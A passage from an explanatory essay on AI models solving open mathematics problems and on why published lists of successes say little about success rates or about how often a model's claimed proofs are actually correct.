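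Aletheia's solution to Problem 1051 draws less on earlier work. It uses a classical criterion, but Feng and colleagues couldn't trace the solution to any particular human argument. Mathematicians working with AI later extended it into a research paper.

Stronger models soon solved much harder problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems with no progress on the main result for at least ten years. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that, according to Alpöge, the public version of Claude Fable then reproduced about half of the ten within 24 hours, without internet access and with a generic prompt. If Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, whose training data ended in January, that data can't have included OpenAI's solutions. About five out of ten is a far better closed-book result than seven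 out of 40, though the ten included only problems that another AI model had solved.

Computational Complexity (2026) reports that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out the full result in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

A published solution to a famous problem like these is very unlikely to have been overlooked. A remark in an old paper can settle an obscure Erdős problem without anyone noticing, but mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and there was a million-dollar prize for a proof. If a valid proof had been in print, somebody would almost certainly have recognized it. Fame usually makes a claim more likely to be familiar to a model, but here it is the best evidence that no published proof existed.

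The proof still relied on much familiar material. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarizes press coverage in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Torres also notes that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. The result shows that a model and an expert together can prove something nobody had proved before, and recall of a finished proof can't explain it. It doesn't show how often Claude is right when it makes a mathematical claim by itself.

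### Why a list of successes gives no rate

Ten solved problems is a success rate of 50% if the model tried 20, or 1% if it tried 1,000. For the August results, eWeek reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems, but that the company hadn't disclosed how many.

Repeated attempts make the rate even harder to infer. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of producing a valid proof each time it tries a certain problem. In 100 independent attempts, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one. If it does, a proof checker picks out the valid proof, and the problem appears on the published list as solved even though most of the model's attempts were wrong.

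OpenAI's next large release did come with a count of the problems tried. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on October 6, announced a broad set of results from an internal model. Leech and colleagues report that the model had tried about 4,000 open problems and that the release covers 372 of them, or 9%. The model completely solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried, and solved special cases of another 27%. Of the 372 results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

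This is much more informative than a list of ten, but the rate applies only to those 4,000 problems. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, and the choice of problems could well explain much of the difference. Some of the successes may also have earlier solutions in obscure papers, as happened with the Erdős problems, though this is less likely for the best-known successes. The release includes 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

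A fixed set of new questions gives a clearer success rate, though usually from a small sample. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted all ten research problems in a set called First Proof. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* lists at least five of the attempts as very likely correct. Five successes in ten are compatible with an underlying rate from about 19% to 81%. OpenAI initially thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis.

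That mistake is a reason to measure a second rate, the share of the answers a model presents as correct that really are. The proportion of open problems solved doesn't measure this, because a model could fail on most problems and still be reliable if it said so each time. Of the 200 answers that passed Aletheia's own check and that people could grade, 31.5% were technically correct. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject the other 68.5%. A chemist who asks whether a new compound will dissolve in water has no such program and would have to run the experiment to find the wrong answers.
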